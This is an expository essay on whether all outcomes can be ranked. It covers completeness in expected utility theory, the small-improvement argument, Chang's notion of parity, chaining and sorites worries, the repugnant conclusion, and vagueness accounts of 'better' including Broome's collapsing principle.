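# Can every pair of outcomes be ranked? Completeness, incomparability and indeterminate comparison

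## What it means for all outcomes to be comparable

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, given what they want and believe. Most of it assumes that, of any two options, a person either prefers one or ranks them as exactly equal. This assumption is called completeness. Hardly anyone would object to it for sums of money, but it is less obvious for two careers, and since the middle of the twentieth century a fair number of economists and philosophers have doubted it. They think that for some pairs of options a person does neither, and that more facts or more thought would not always change this. The parallel claim about value, that of any two outcomes either one is better or they are equally good, has drawn the same objection.

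An outcome here is a full description of how things turn out, as far as the chooser cares. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as preferred as y" (or, where the subject is value, "x is at least as good as y"). Completeness is then the claim that for all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, builds the rest of the vocabulary from the same symbol:

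- x ≻ y, strict preference: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- x ∼ y, indifference: x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.
- A gap: neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds. (Lederman's own word is "incomparable", which has a narrower meaning below.)

So completeness means that there are no gaps. A gap can look like indifference, because in both cases the person prefers neither option, but the two differ in what happens when one option is slightly improved. Suppose x ∼ y, x⁺ is slightly better than x, and ≽ is transitive, meaning that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together give x ≽ z. Then x⁺ ≽ x and x ≽ y give x⁺ ≽ y. If y ≽ x⁺ also held, then together with x ≽ y it would give x ≽ x⁺, which contradicts the assumption that x⁺ is strictly better than x. Hence x⁺ ≻ y, so even a slight improvement to one option is enough to end indifference.

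A gap can survive the extra coin. The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes a lack of preference that is "insensitive to mild sweetening". Sweetening is a small change that makes an option slightly better in a respect the chooser cares about, and souring is a small change for the worse. (Whether real comparisons behave like this is the business of the small-improvement argument.)

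### Two careers

Suppose someone scores careers on how interesting the work is and how secure it is. Career A scores (10, 0) and career B scores (0, 10). One career beats another only when it scores higher on both dimensions, so x ≽ y means that x scores higher on both or that the two have identical scores. An improved version of A, called A⁺, scores (11, 1).

A⁺ beats A, since 11 is more than 10 and 1 is more than 0. Neither A nor B beats the other. A⁺ does not beat B either, because it is still far behind on security, and B does not beat A⁺. A and B are not tied, because if they were, A⁺ would have to beat B. So there is a gap between A and B and another between A⁺ and B. The same numbers also illustrate souring, since A is a slightly soured A⁺ and B still does not beat it.

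The relation in this example is transitive, so gaps are at least consistent with orderly preferences. The example isn't evidence that anyone has such preferences, because the gaps come from a stipulated rule. The rule is also severe, since A would still not beat B if A's first score rose to a million and its second stayed at 0. Lederman starts from nearly the same rule, except that his lets an outcome tie on one dimension and still be better, and he calls it implausible for many applications. He notes that people who defend gaps generally think a big enough improvement on one dimension would make an outcome better overall.

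### Where the theorem needs completeness

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind expected utility theory. Its four conditions on preferences between lotteries are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if a lottery ranks between a better one and a worse one, some probabilistic mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that a person prefers lottery f to lottery g if and only if they prefer a mixture of f with any lottery h to a mixture of g with h in the same proportions.

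If all four hold, some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that the person ranks lotteries by their expected value of u. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

To find a person's utilities, we can assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome x in between, we then offer them a choice between x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. They take the lottery when p is close to 1 and x when p is close to 0. If their preferences satisfy the four conditions, they are indifferent at exactly one p, which is the utility of x. Without completeness, there may be no such p. For example, they might prefer the lottery whenever p is above 0.7, prefer x whenever p is below 0.4, and have no ranking in between, in which case no single number is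 the utility of x.

Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a person who maximizes the expected value of a single utility function u has no gaps in their ranking, whatever u is. Either u assigns a larger number to one of careers A and B, or it assigns them equal numbers, in which case A⁺ gets a larger number than B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that completeness was a weak point. They allowed that it might be more realistic to admit people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable, and they thought that how often this happens was a question of fact. The mathematician Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops the assumption. In a passage that Lederman quotes, Aumann calls completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory.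 In his view, real people fall short of all the axioms, but completeness, unlike the others, is also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", because a person could have gaps in their preferences without making a mistake.

One common defence of completeness, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports, is that "people, in the end, make choices." But a person who chooses A over B may prefer A, be indifferent between the two, or have no ranking of them and have tossed a coin. The strength of the defence depends on what "preference" means. If it means whatever a person's choices reveal, completeness is almost guaranteed. If it means a state of mind, Lederman thinks it natural to expect gaps. Olivier Cailloux and Sébastien Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, propose a definition in between, on which a person prefers a to b only if the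 attraction to a lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes of context. Experiments can then test whether a person's preferences are complete.

The statistician Leonard Savage tried another approach, which *Constructive Decision Theory* also describes. He worked with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete almost trivially, because two options cannot each be preferred to the other. But if there are gaps like the one in the careers example, the relation is not transitive, because A⁺ is not preferred to B and B is not preferred to A, yet A⁺ *is* preferred to A. The theorem requires both completeness and transitivity.

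### One scale or only one ranking

The idea that all outcomes are "reducible" to something common has two readings. The stronger reading is that every outcome has some amount of value, measured in units on a single scale. The weaker reading, which is what completeness claims about outcomes, is only that every outcome has a place in a single ranking, which doesn't imply anything about how far apart the outcomes are.

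A ranking can exist without a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the word "incommensurable" to the side and diagonal of a square. The diagonal is longer, but Greek mathematicians, who did not recognize irrational numbers, had no common unit for both lengths. Ruth Chang makes the same point about value in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Giving money to Oxfam may be morally better than buying a new car with it, even though there may be no unit that measures the worth of both. In the careers example, someone might compare careers by how interesting the work is and use security only to break ties. That person ranks every pair of careers, with A⁺ above A and A above B, but has no rate for trading interest against security.

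The two readings are closer than these examples suggest once lotteries are included. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from a ranking of lotteries as well as outcomes, and derived a unit from that ranking instead of assuming one. So a critic who accepts a complete ranking of outcomes but rejects any common scale has to explain why the theorem doesn't establish one. They could deny that the ranking extends to all lotteries, or reject continuity or independence. (The person who uses security only to break ties violates continuity.) Or they could accept the numbers but deny that they measure *value*, which seems a respectable reply, since the theorem shows only that the numbers represent a pattern of preference.

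Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). Joseph Raz, whose work shaped much of the debate, used it interchangeably with "incomparable". The 2021 revision of the encyclopedia entry recommended keeping it for the lack of a cardinal scale, that is, a scale with units. The next revision, *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), instead uses it for pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good. "Gap" is a safer term for such pairs because it doesn't imply any explanation of them.

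### Better for whom, and in what respect

A gap in a person's preferences is different from a gap in value. Someone may have no preference between two outcomes even though one is better, perhaps because they have never thought about it. Someone may also have a preference where there is a gap in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that x is better than y just in case reason requires a preference for x. On this view, where reason permits a preference either way, neither outcome is better, and a person may still prefer one of them without error. If this is right, people could have complete preferences even if there were many gaps in value, so an experiment that found no gaps in preferences would not settle whether there are gaps in value.

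Comparing the value of two items also requires a respect in which to compare them, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, and career B is better than A⁺ in security, 10 to 1. We can't infer from either fact how the items compare overall. Sometimes the respect does not apply to the items, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than beauty. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and sets them aside, since no real choice depends on comparing them.

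### Four explanations of an apparent gap

Suppose someone has considered careers A and B at length, cannot rank them, and still cannot rank them when A is replaced by A⁺. There are at least four possible explanations.

One is ignorance. Perhaps the better career is the one with the higher weighted total, and the correct weights are 0.42 for interest and 0.58 for security. Then B scores 5.8, A scores 4.2 and A⁺ scores 5.2. B is better than both, but the person cannot tell. An observer may also be ignorant of someone else's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke describe an analyst who knows only that a client prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one scoring (0, 4, 0). If changing a score that two options share never affects their order, the analyst can infer that the client prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). The analyst can infer nothing about how the client ranks (1, 1, 1) and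 (0, 2, 2), but the client may still have a firm preference between them.

The trouble may instead be vagueness. A word is vague when it has borderline cases. Some people, for example, are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know how many hairs they have. Perhaps "better career" is also vague, and its meaning allows any weight on interest from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on security. If interest gets a weight of 0.6, A beats B by 6 to 4 and A⁺ beats B by 7 to 4. If it gets 0.4, A loses to B by 6 to 4 and A⁺ loses by 6 to 5. Each weight gives a complete ranking, but nothing settles which weight is right. So it is neither true nor false that A is better than B, or that A⁺ is better than B.

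Incomparability is a stronger claim. On Chang's definition, two items are incomparable when it is *false* that any positive relation holds between them in the relevant respect. A positive relation is one like "better than", which tells us how two things stand to each other, where "not better than" only tells us how they do not. There are then no correct weights for anyone to discover and no borderline case of "better" either. (Usage has shifted here as well. Chang, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection, had counted a pair as incomparable whenever no positive relation was true of it, which takes in the vague cases.)

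The remaining possibility is that the careers stand in a positive relation that the usual list leaves out. Chang imagines someone who recognizes only "better" and "worse", and who therefore concludes that two identical bowls of ice cream cannot be compared for taste. This person has overlooked the relation "equally good". Chang thinks that people who stop at three relations may be making the same kind of mistake, and calls the proposed fourth relation parity. Her example shows that "incomparable" does not follow by definition from "not better, not worse, not equal", but a separate argument is needed to establish whether a fourth relation exists.

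All four look alike to the chooser, who finds no ranking and still finds none when A becomes A⁺. They also need not exclude one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz accepted both incomparability and indeterminacy, and attributed the indeterminacy to language in general. Showing that many gaps are only vagueness would therefore not show that the rest are.

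## Judgments about cases: small improvements and the proposal of a fourth relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Raz in which a person could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career, say one that paid $1,000 more, would be better than the musical one. It did not seem better to Raz, so he concluded that the original two careers were incomparable rather than equal.

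Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named this the small-improvement argument and gave it a general form. Let A be the legal career, A⁺ the better-paid version of it and B the musical career. Then:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A⁺ is better than A.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, A⁺ would be better than B, because it is better than A.
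5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally as good as B.

Steps 1 and 3 are judgments about the case, and most of the dispute is over whether to trust them. Step 4 rests on what Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls the substitutability of equality: if two items are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect.

Step 2 looks sound, but all the comparisons must be made in the same respect. Two philosophers suggested to Chang that an extra $1,000 might make A a better *legal* career without making it a better career. She answers by comparing two legal careers, one in public interest law and one in corporate law, and asking only which is the better legal career. The $1,000 then certainly counts, but it still need not determine which of the two is better.

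The idea is older than Raz's example. In 1954 Savage used a small improvement to tell indifference from preference, though he was not trying to show that any options were incomparable. R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave another in 1974, about a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, and also between her virtue and $1,500, but prefers $1,500 to $1,000. De Sousa chose to call her virtue and the money incomparable.

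Those versions were about preferences. In the 1980s Raz and Derek Parfit applied the argument to value, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Neither the Novelist nor the First Poet is better than the other, and the Second Poet is a little better than the First. Parfit thought that the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist. Unlike Raz, he did not conclude that poets and novelists are incomparable.

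### Perhaps we just don't know

If you have no idea which of two sealed boxes contains more money, you may still have no idea after someone tapes a dollar to one of them. It would be silly to infer that neither box contains more and that the amounts are not equal either. Comparing careers might be similar. In the earlier careers example, the weights of 0.42 and 0.58 are hidden, so we can't rank the careers even though one is in fact better.

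This objection seriously weakens the argument as Raz first put it. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, shows that Raz started from attitudes, such as a person's indifference between two drinks, inferred a judgment about how the options compare, and from that judgment inferred a fact about how they compare. Donald Regan pointed out that someone who is merely uncertain how the options compare could rationally have the same attitudes. Chang therefore starts instead from the judgment that neither option is better, though that judgment could still be wrong.

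Her main reply is to look for cases that leave nothing to be ignorant about. Someone tastes a cup of strong coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. If the question is only which tastes better *to them*, their own judgment seems to settle it. Jeff McMahan objected that the taste of the first drink fades from memory before one has savoured the second, which he said had happened to him with whiskies. Chang suggests using two dresses instead, since both can be seen at once. In a less trivial case, a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches may judge that neither would be less painful overall and that they would not be equally painful.

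One case of this kind is enough to refute completeness, but a defender could concede that it fails for tea and coffee and still defend it for careers, lives and systems of justice, where nobody's say-so makes a comparison true. To address such cases, Chang imagines a philosophy department that has to decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in print. The committee reads everything, argues for weeks and collects opinions from around the world, then concludes that neither has shown more. Chang thinks this research gives the members positive evidence that neither is better, rather than just leaving them unable to decide. Anyone who says that the members don't know how the candidates compare has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

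But the judgment that neither candidate is better could have a fairly ordinary explanation. A long comparison of two candidates with offsetting strengths gives good evidence that they are *close*, and people easily move from "they are close and I can't separate them" to "neither is better". In *Hard Choices*, Chang replies that we need only be practically certain, as someone can be certain enough that they turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. That seems a sensible standard for deciding what to do, but it is less obviously the right one for deciding whether a hidden ranking exists.

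Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not depend on judgments about particular items. Suppose X and Y are two very different careers, and X becomes worse than Y if we cut its salary enough and better than Y if we raise it enough. Assume also that a single dollar can never turn a career that is worse than Y into one that is better. Then some version of X in between is neither better nor worse than Y. It can't be equal to Y either, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a dollar would be enough to turn a worse career into a better one.

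The reasoning is valid, but the assumption is strong. A dollar does make this kind of difference elsewhere, since $9.50 is worth less than a ten-dollar note and $10.50 is worth more. Chang's assumption concerns only items very different in kind, but someone who believes in hidden rankings will say that a dollar makes the difference there too, at a point we cannot locate. So the cases of taste and pain are still the best evidence against the ignorance reply, and how far that evidence extends to careers depends on how similar we think careers are to those cases.

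### Completeness or transitivity

Even someone who accepts the judgments can reject step 4, because the substitutability of equality includes a form of transitivity. Raleigh (2023) argues in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that if we keep the judgments and assume completeness, A and B must be equally good, since neither is better. Transitivity then fails, because A⁺ is better than A and A is equal to B, but A⁺ is not better than B. The judgments are inconsistent with the combination of completeness and transitivity, and we need some other reason to give up one rather than the other.

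How much transitivity the argument needs is a question that van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, answer exactly. They notice that the small change to x need not be an improvement. It can also be a worsening, or a variation that leaves x exactly as good as before. In all three cases neither x nor y is better than the other, and a different principle rules out a tie between them:

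| Change to x | Further judgments | Principle that rules out a tie between x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, x⁺ | x⁺ is better than x but not better than y | If a is better than b, and b equals c, then a is better than c |
| Worsening, x⁻ | x is better than x⁻ but y is not | If a equals b, and b is better than c, then a is better than c |
| Neutral variant, x̂ | x̂ equals x, but x̂ is better than y or y is better than x̂ | If a equals b, and b equals c, then a equals c |

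In their example of a neutral variant, a music lover enjoys Bob Dylan's two Amsterdam concerts of 2009 equally and has no preference between the first concert and a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but prefers the second concert to the opera because Dylan sang a particular song that night. If indifference is transitive, the music lover can't be indifferent between the first concert and the opera, so there must be a gap.

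A weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough to show that there is a gap *somewhere* among the three options. It forbids any circle of "at least as good as" that contains even one "better than". Suppose that x and y are equal. Then y can't be at least as good as x⁺, since that would complete the circle from x to y to x⁺ and back to x, with x⁺ better than x. By assumption, x⁺ is not better than y either, so the gap is between x⁺ and y instead.

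This pattern of judgments does not by itself show that the ranking is incomplete. If we forbid only cycles made up entirely of "better than", A⁺ can be better than A while B is exactly as good as each of them, and this ranking is complete. It even has best options, since A⁺ and B are each at least as good as every other option.

The drawback of saving completeness this way is that a person with that ranking could swap A⁺ for B and B for A, because each swap is between equals, and then pay a small sum to get back from A to A⁺. Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. If rational choice requires only Suzumura consistency, van Hees and his co-authors conclude, small changes create a problem for rational choice only when the ranking is complete. This is roughly the opposite of what people usually take the argument to show.

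Raleigh weakly favours keeping transitivity, which seems the better choice for value. Without it, we would have to say that two legal careers are each *exactly* as good as the same musical career even though one legal career is better than the other, and it is hard to see what "exactly as good" would then mean. Some philosophers accept this. Larry Temkin, for instance, suggests that an item may have no fixed value, only a value relative to whatever we compare it with. But most people will take the judgments, if true, as evidence of a gap in the ranking.

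### Rough equality and parity

Two things may still be comparable when neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Parfit asked whether either Proust or Keats must have been the greater writer if they were not "exactly equally as great". He thought not, and he thought more knowledge would not help, because comparisons between such different writers are inherently rough. The two can be roughly equal, or "imprecisely equally good", as he later put it. A third writer may then be slightly better than one of them without being better than the other.

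Parfit thought the usual picture, on which the goodness of things corresponds to points on a line, was false of things that differ greatly in quality. In his view, five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement, and this was not due to a defect in our words or our information. In conversation he sometimes counted six relations, a precise and an imprecise version of each of "better", "worse" and "equally good".

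Chang (2016), in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, accepts that comparisons can be imprecise but disputes the number of relations involved. She argues that "imprecisely better" is a way of being better, but that "imprecisely equal" is not a way of being equal, because equality is transitive and this relation is not. Two items can each be imprecisely equal to a third even though one of the two is better than the other. She also argues that very different things can sometimes be equal in the ordinary sense. If enjoyment is coarse-grained, coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate might be so evenly matched that any noticeable improvement to one would make it more enjoyable than the other. If so, very different items can be better, worse, equal or imprecisely equal, and Chang calls this fourth relation parity.

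She explains parity in terms of the difference in value between two items. Such a difference can have a direction, which favours one of the items, and it can have a size:

| Relation | Does the difference favour one item? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | More than zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | More than zero |
| Incomparable | There is no difference, not even a zero one | None |

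Her standard example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. They were creative in very different ways, so the difference between them has some size, but both were geniuses, and the difference favours neither. She admits that a difference with a size and no direction sounds odd. Two weights on a balance can't differ in this way, but she asks why justice or beauty should behave like weight.

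Chang's notion of parity is coherent and fits the small-improvement cases. Michelangelo can be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly improved Michelangelo, although the improved Michelangelo is more creative than the real one. But incomparability fits those cases just as well. To show that parity exists, Chang needs a separate argument that two items are sometimes comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

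### Goods of different kinds

One older argument for incomparability begins with value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values. Mozart's creativity was musical and Michelangelo's was visual, and this difference might seem enough to make them incomparable. Chang replies by imagining a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, even though one composed and the other sculpts. We can nearly always compare a superb example of one kind of thing with a pitiful example of another, so a difference in kind does not by itself prevent comparison.

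Raz also argued that part of being someone's friend is refusing to put a price on the friendship. A person who would weigh it against a sum of money either misunderstands friendship or does not have it. On this view, friendship and money are constitutively incommensurable, meaning that their incomparability is part of what makes friendship the good it is.

Chang's thesis treats such cases as "emphatic" comparisons between a higher good and a lower one. People who would be appalled at selling a friend for $1,000 see nothing wrong with giving up $1,000 to keep a friend. If friendship and money were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, and it would be puzzling that only the first exchange shocks people. The refusal to sell makes more sense if friendship ranks far above money.

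This seems right, but it counts only against the claim that friendship and money have no ranking. Someone can rank friendships above toaster ovens and still deny that any unit measures both, perhaps because awe and respect are fitting attitudes toward a friendship but absurd toward a toaster oven. Chang also reports that argument, with some sympathy.

### From a bad sculptor to Michelangelo

Chang's argument that items in a gap can be comparable starts from Talentlessi. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the steps of this "chaining argument" roughly as follows:

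1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the next in a single respect.
4. If two very different items are comparable, a slight change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
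5. So Mozart is comparable with the second sculptor, and the third, and eventually with Michelangelo.
6. So Mozart and Michelangelo stand in some relation other than "better", "worse" and "equally good".

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Chang finds it "just plain hard to believe" that a tiny change to one career could abolish any comparison with another, but she allows exceptions. Suppose we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but adding one unit to the 9 in the second pair gives (10, 10), which is comparable with (10, 9) because it is better. The rule in the previous section's careers example works in much the same way. Chang therefore restricts step 4 to cases in which we can balance one respect against another, as she thinks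 we usually can with careers and artists.

Step 3 can also fail. If a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the lawyer may join "the ranks of upper-class swells", which is a new consideration and not just more pay. Chang needs only one series without such a jump, and the series of sculptors seems to be one.

A more serious worry is that the argument has the form of a heap paradox, or "sorites". A person with £1 is not rich, and adding £1 never makes someone rich who was not rich before. It follows, after enough steps, that a millionaire is not rich. This conclusion is false, and the argument goes wrong because "rich" is vague, which makes each step look harmless. Perhaps step 4 looks harmless because "comparable" is vague too.

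Chang replies that arguments of this form are not always bad, since mathematicians use the same form to prove that something holds of every whole number. She also suggests that "comparable", unlike "rich" or "bald", does not come in degrees, though she is not sure that this is decisive. Her main answer is that hard comparisons are not borderline cases.

To show this she imagines that Jack has to sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile when nothing depends on the result. Jack can flip a coin. If Jill sorts Herbert the other way, the two of them have no real disagreement. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. A coin flip would not be a proper way to settle it. (Whether vagueness can explain hard comparisons anyway is a larger dispute, which turns on the logic of "better".)

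Elson objects that this answers only half of the worry. Someone can agree that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case, and hold that they are definitely incomparable, while adding that the edge of comparability is vague. Talentlessi is definitely comparable with Mozart, Michelangelo definitely is not, and some of the sculptors in between are borderline. Similarly, a person with £1 million is not a borderline case of being rich, yet the argument about riches is still a fallacy. It does not help much that comparability seems to be all or nothing, because for someone who believes in incomparability, the comparable sculptors in the lower part of the series are just those worse than Mozart, and it may well be vague where "worse" stops applying.

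If the edge is sharp, there is a last comparable sculptor, and step 4 is false at exactly that point. But anyone who believes in a sharp edge already rejects step 4, so the rest of the argument gives them no new reason to change their mind. Elson concludes that the argument is either a heap paradox or no use against the people it is meant to persuade. He does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, but he removes the main argument for thinking that items in a gap are ever comparable. Step 4 is also about as compelling as we would expect if it were only a product of vagueness.

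### Parity as permission to prefer either

Rabinowicz, inspired by the philosopher Joshua Gert, defines parity without relying on the chaining argument. He takes "x is better than y" to mean that reason requires preferring x to y. He counts x and y as on a par when it is permissible to prefer x to y and also permissible to prefer y to x.

Suppose that reason permits three rankings of the careers: A⁺ above A above B, B above A⁺ above A, and A⁺ above B above A. A⁺ is above A in all three, so reason requires a preference for A⁺ over A, and A⁺ is better. The order of A and B varies across the rankings, as does the order of A⁺ and B, so both pairs are on a par. These are the judgments in Raz's example, and each person still has an ordinary, complete ranking.

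The same analysis also yields other relations. A person comparing two items can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. Each of these four responses is either permissible or not, and at least one must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations, only some of which count as parity.

This is probably the clearest account of what parity could be, though it explains value in terms of the attitudes that reason permits, and Chang notes that we might reject that view of value. Johan Gustafsson objects that the account allows for a non-standard relation between values but only the traditional relations between preferences, none of which corresponds to parity. Yet the small-improvement argument applies to preferences too, and de Sousa's version was about what a woman prefers. If such arguments establish new relations, Gustafsson reasons,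 they should also establish them for preferences, and the account is too narrow. If they don't, there was little reason to make room for new value relations. A defender can answer that having no preference is enough to describe de Sousa's case, but this raises the question of why "no ranking" is not also enough for values.

### A series of populations

Parfit used imprecision in population ethics, the study of how good outcomes are when they contain different numbers of people. In the first of a series of outcomes, ten billion people all have excellent lives, at a well-being level of 100. Each later outcome has twice as many people at a level one lower, down to level 1, where about 6 × 10³⁹ people have lives barely worth living. Each outcome seems better than the one before, since a slight loss in quality comes with a great many more good lives. If so, and if "better" is transitive, the last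 outcome is better than the first. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

One way out is to say that at some level, for example 80, any fall in quality makes an outcome worse, however many people we add. Few people believe this. Parfit suggests a weaker claim, that no number of people below a certain range of levels would make an outcome *better*, though near the edge of the range the larger population may be imprecisely equal rather than worse. Some steps in the series are then not improvements, so the inference from the first outcome to the last fails.

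Chang thinks that even this is too strong, because an outcome with enough people living middle-class lives might be better than *some* outcome in which everyone is slightly richer. She thinks neighbouring outcomes need to be on a par only in one stretch of the series, because a single step that is not an improvement breaks the chain.

This works for a series whose population sizes are fixed in advance. But suppose that when the population doubles, the outcome at level 79 is on a par with the one at level 80. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can instead multiply the population by a thousand, or by a billion. If some multiple makes the outcome at level 79 better, they can use it and then do the same at level 78. If such a multiple exists at every level, for every population they might have reached by then, they will arrive at level 1 with a population that is better than the first.

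Anyone who denies the repugnant conclusion for *every* size of population must accept that at some step no multiple of the population is large enough to make the larger population better. Since it is implausible that the larger population is always worse, they need a gap in the ranking that remains however many people we add. This is very close to the claim by Parfit that Chang hoped to do without.

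Such a gap is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the chaining argument. The gaps between careers close when the salary rises far enough, and Chang says in a note that exceptions, where no number of small improvements would ever be enough, are hard to find. The population series requires such an exception, and it also requires a small change to have a very large effect. If additional good lives make an outcome better, then a much larger population at level 80 is better than the original one at that level, and we can make it better by as much as we like by adding more people. But if everyone in the larger population were lowered to 79, it would no longer be better, whatever its size.

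If the two outcomes are now incomparable, a slight change in one respect has made comparable outcomes incomparable, which step 4 of the chaining argument rules out (at least if populations of such unequal size count as very different items). If they are on a par, they are still comparable, which is consistent with step 4. But step 4 was attractive because a small change in one respect seemed unlikely to have much effect, and here such a change cancels an advantage of any size.

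Both Parfit and Chang allow that the edges of the range may be indeterminate, so that no single fall in quality accounts for the whole change. This is a natural view of populations. Elson argues similarly, on behalf of those who think Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, that a series of harmless-looking steps can cross a vague boundary.

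## Evidence from language: vagueness and the logic of "better"

If the boundary between comparable and incomparable outcomes can be vague, perhaps all apparent incomparability is just vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and Raz's two careers may be one of them. Someone who judges that neither career is better would then be making an understandable mistake, since it is true only that neither is *definitely* better.

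### Borderline cases of "better"

In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Constantinescu (2011) contrasts two accounts of the hard cases. On the standard account, which he traces to Raz, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds. On the other account, it is indeterminate which of them holds. Completeness is false if the standard account is right about even one pair, but it may still be true if the other account is right about every pair, because one of the three relations may hold even when it is indeterminate which.

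In the earlier careers example, A scored (10, 0), B (0, 10) and A⁺ (11, 1), and the meaning of "better career" allowed any weight on interest from 0.4 to 0.6. On one leading theory of vagueness, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Each weight is one way of making "better career" precise. Three of them give these results:

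| Weight on interest | A | B | A⁺ | "Neither A nor B is better" | "A⁺ is not better than B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | False | True |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | True | False |
| 0.58 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.8 | False | False |

The small-improvement argument needs both of the judgments in the last two columns. Each is true at some weights and false at others, so neither is definitely true. They are never true together, because A and B tie only at a weight of 0.5, where A⁺ beats B. Their conjunction is therefore definitely false, though neither judgment is definitely false by itself. The argument may be so persuasive because we check the judgments one at a time and each time find, correctly, that neither career is definitely better.

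At every weight, A is better, B is better, or they are equally good. So it is true that one of the three relations holds, but it isn't true of any particular one. Supervaluationists likewise say that a man with thinning hair is either bald or not bald, even though neither description is true of him.

The table assumes that every acceptable way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, but vagueness alone doesn't guarantee this. Some might leave gaps, such as the rule that a better career must score higher on both dimensions. Completeness would then be true on some precise meanings and false on others, and so, on this view, neither true nor false.

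### Can a gap have vague edges?

The philosopher John Broome argues in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997) that it cannot be true both that some pairs of careers are borderline cases and that others are definitely unranked. His argument depends on the collapsing principle, which he applies to every comparative: whenever "y is F-er than x" is false and "x is F-er than y" is not, "x is F-er than y" is true.

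In one of his examples, someone compares an adventurous career with a secure one, and we vary the salary of the secure one. Suppose that the adventurous career is better when the secure one pays $30,000, and that the secure one is better when it pays $150,000. Suppose also that there is a real gap at $60,000, where it is false that either career is better and false that they are equally good. The gap has to end somewhere between $60,000 and $150,000, and it seems unlikely that a single dollar ends it. So let $72,000 be a borderline case, at which it is neither true nor false that the secure career is better. Then:

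1. At $60,000, it is false that the adventurous career is better.
2. It is also false at $72,000. If the adventurous career were better than the secure one at $72,000, it would be better than the same job at $60,000 too.
3. At $72,000, it is not false that the secure career is better, since this is a borderline case.
4. By the collapsing principle, the secure career is better at $72,000.
5. But then $72,000 is not a borderline case, which contradicts the assumption.

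The same reasoning applies at the lower end of the gap. So if there are real gaps, they have sharp edges, and at some point one more dollar turns a career that is definitely not better into one that definitely is. Broome finds this hard to believe of any ordinary comparative, since nobody could detect where the edge was. He concludes that the entire zone is vague, and that wherever it is indeterminate whether the secure career is better, it is also indeterminate whether the adventurous one is better.

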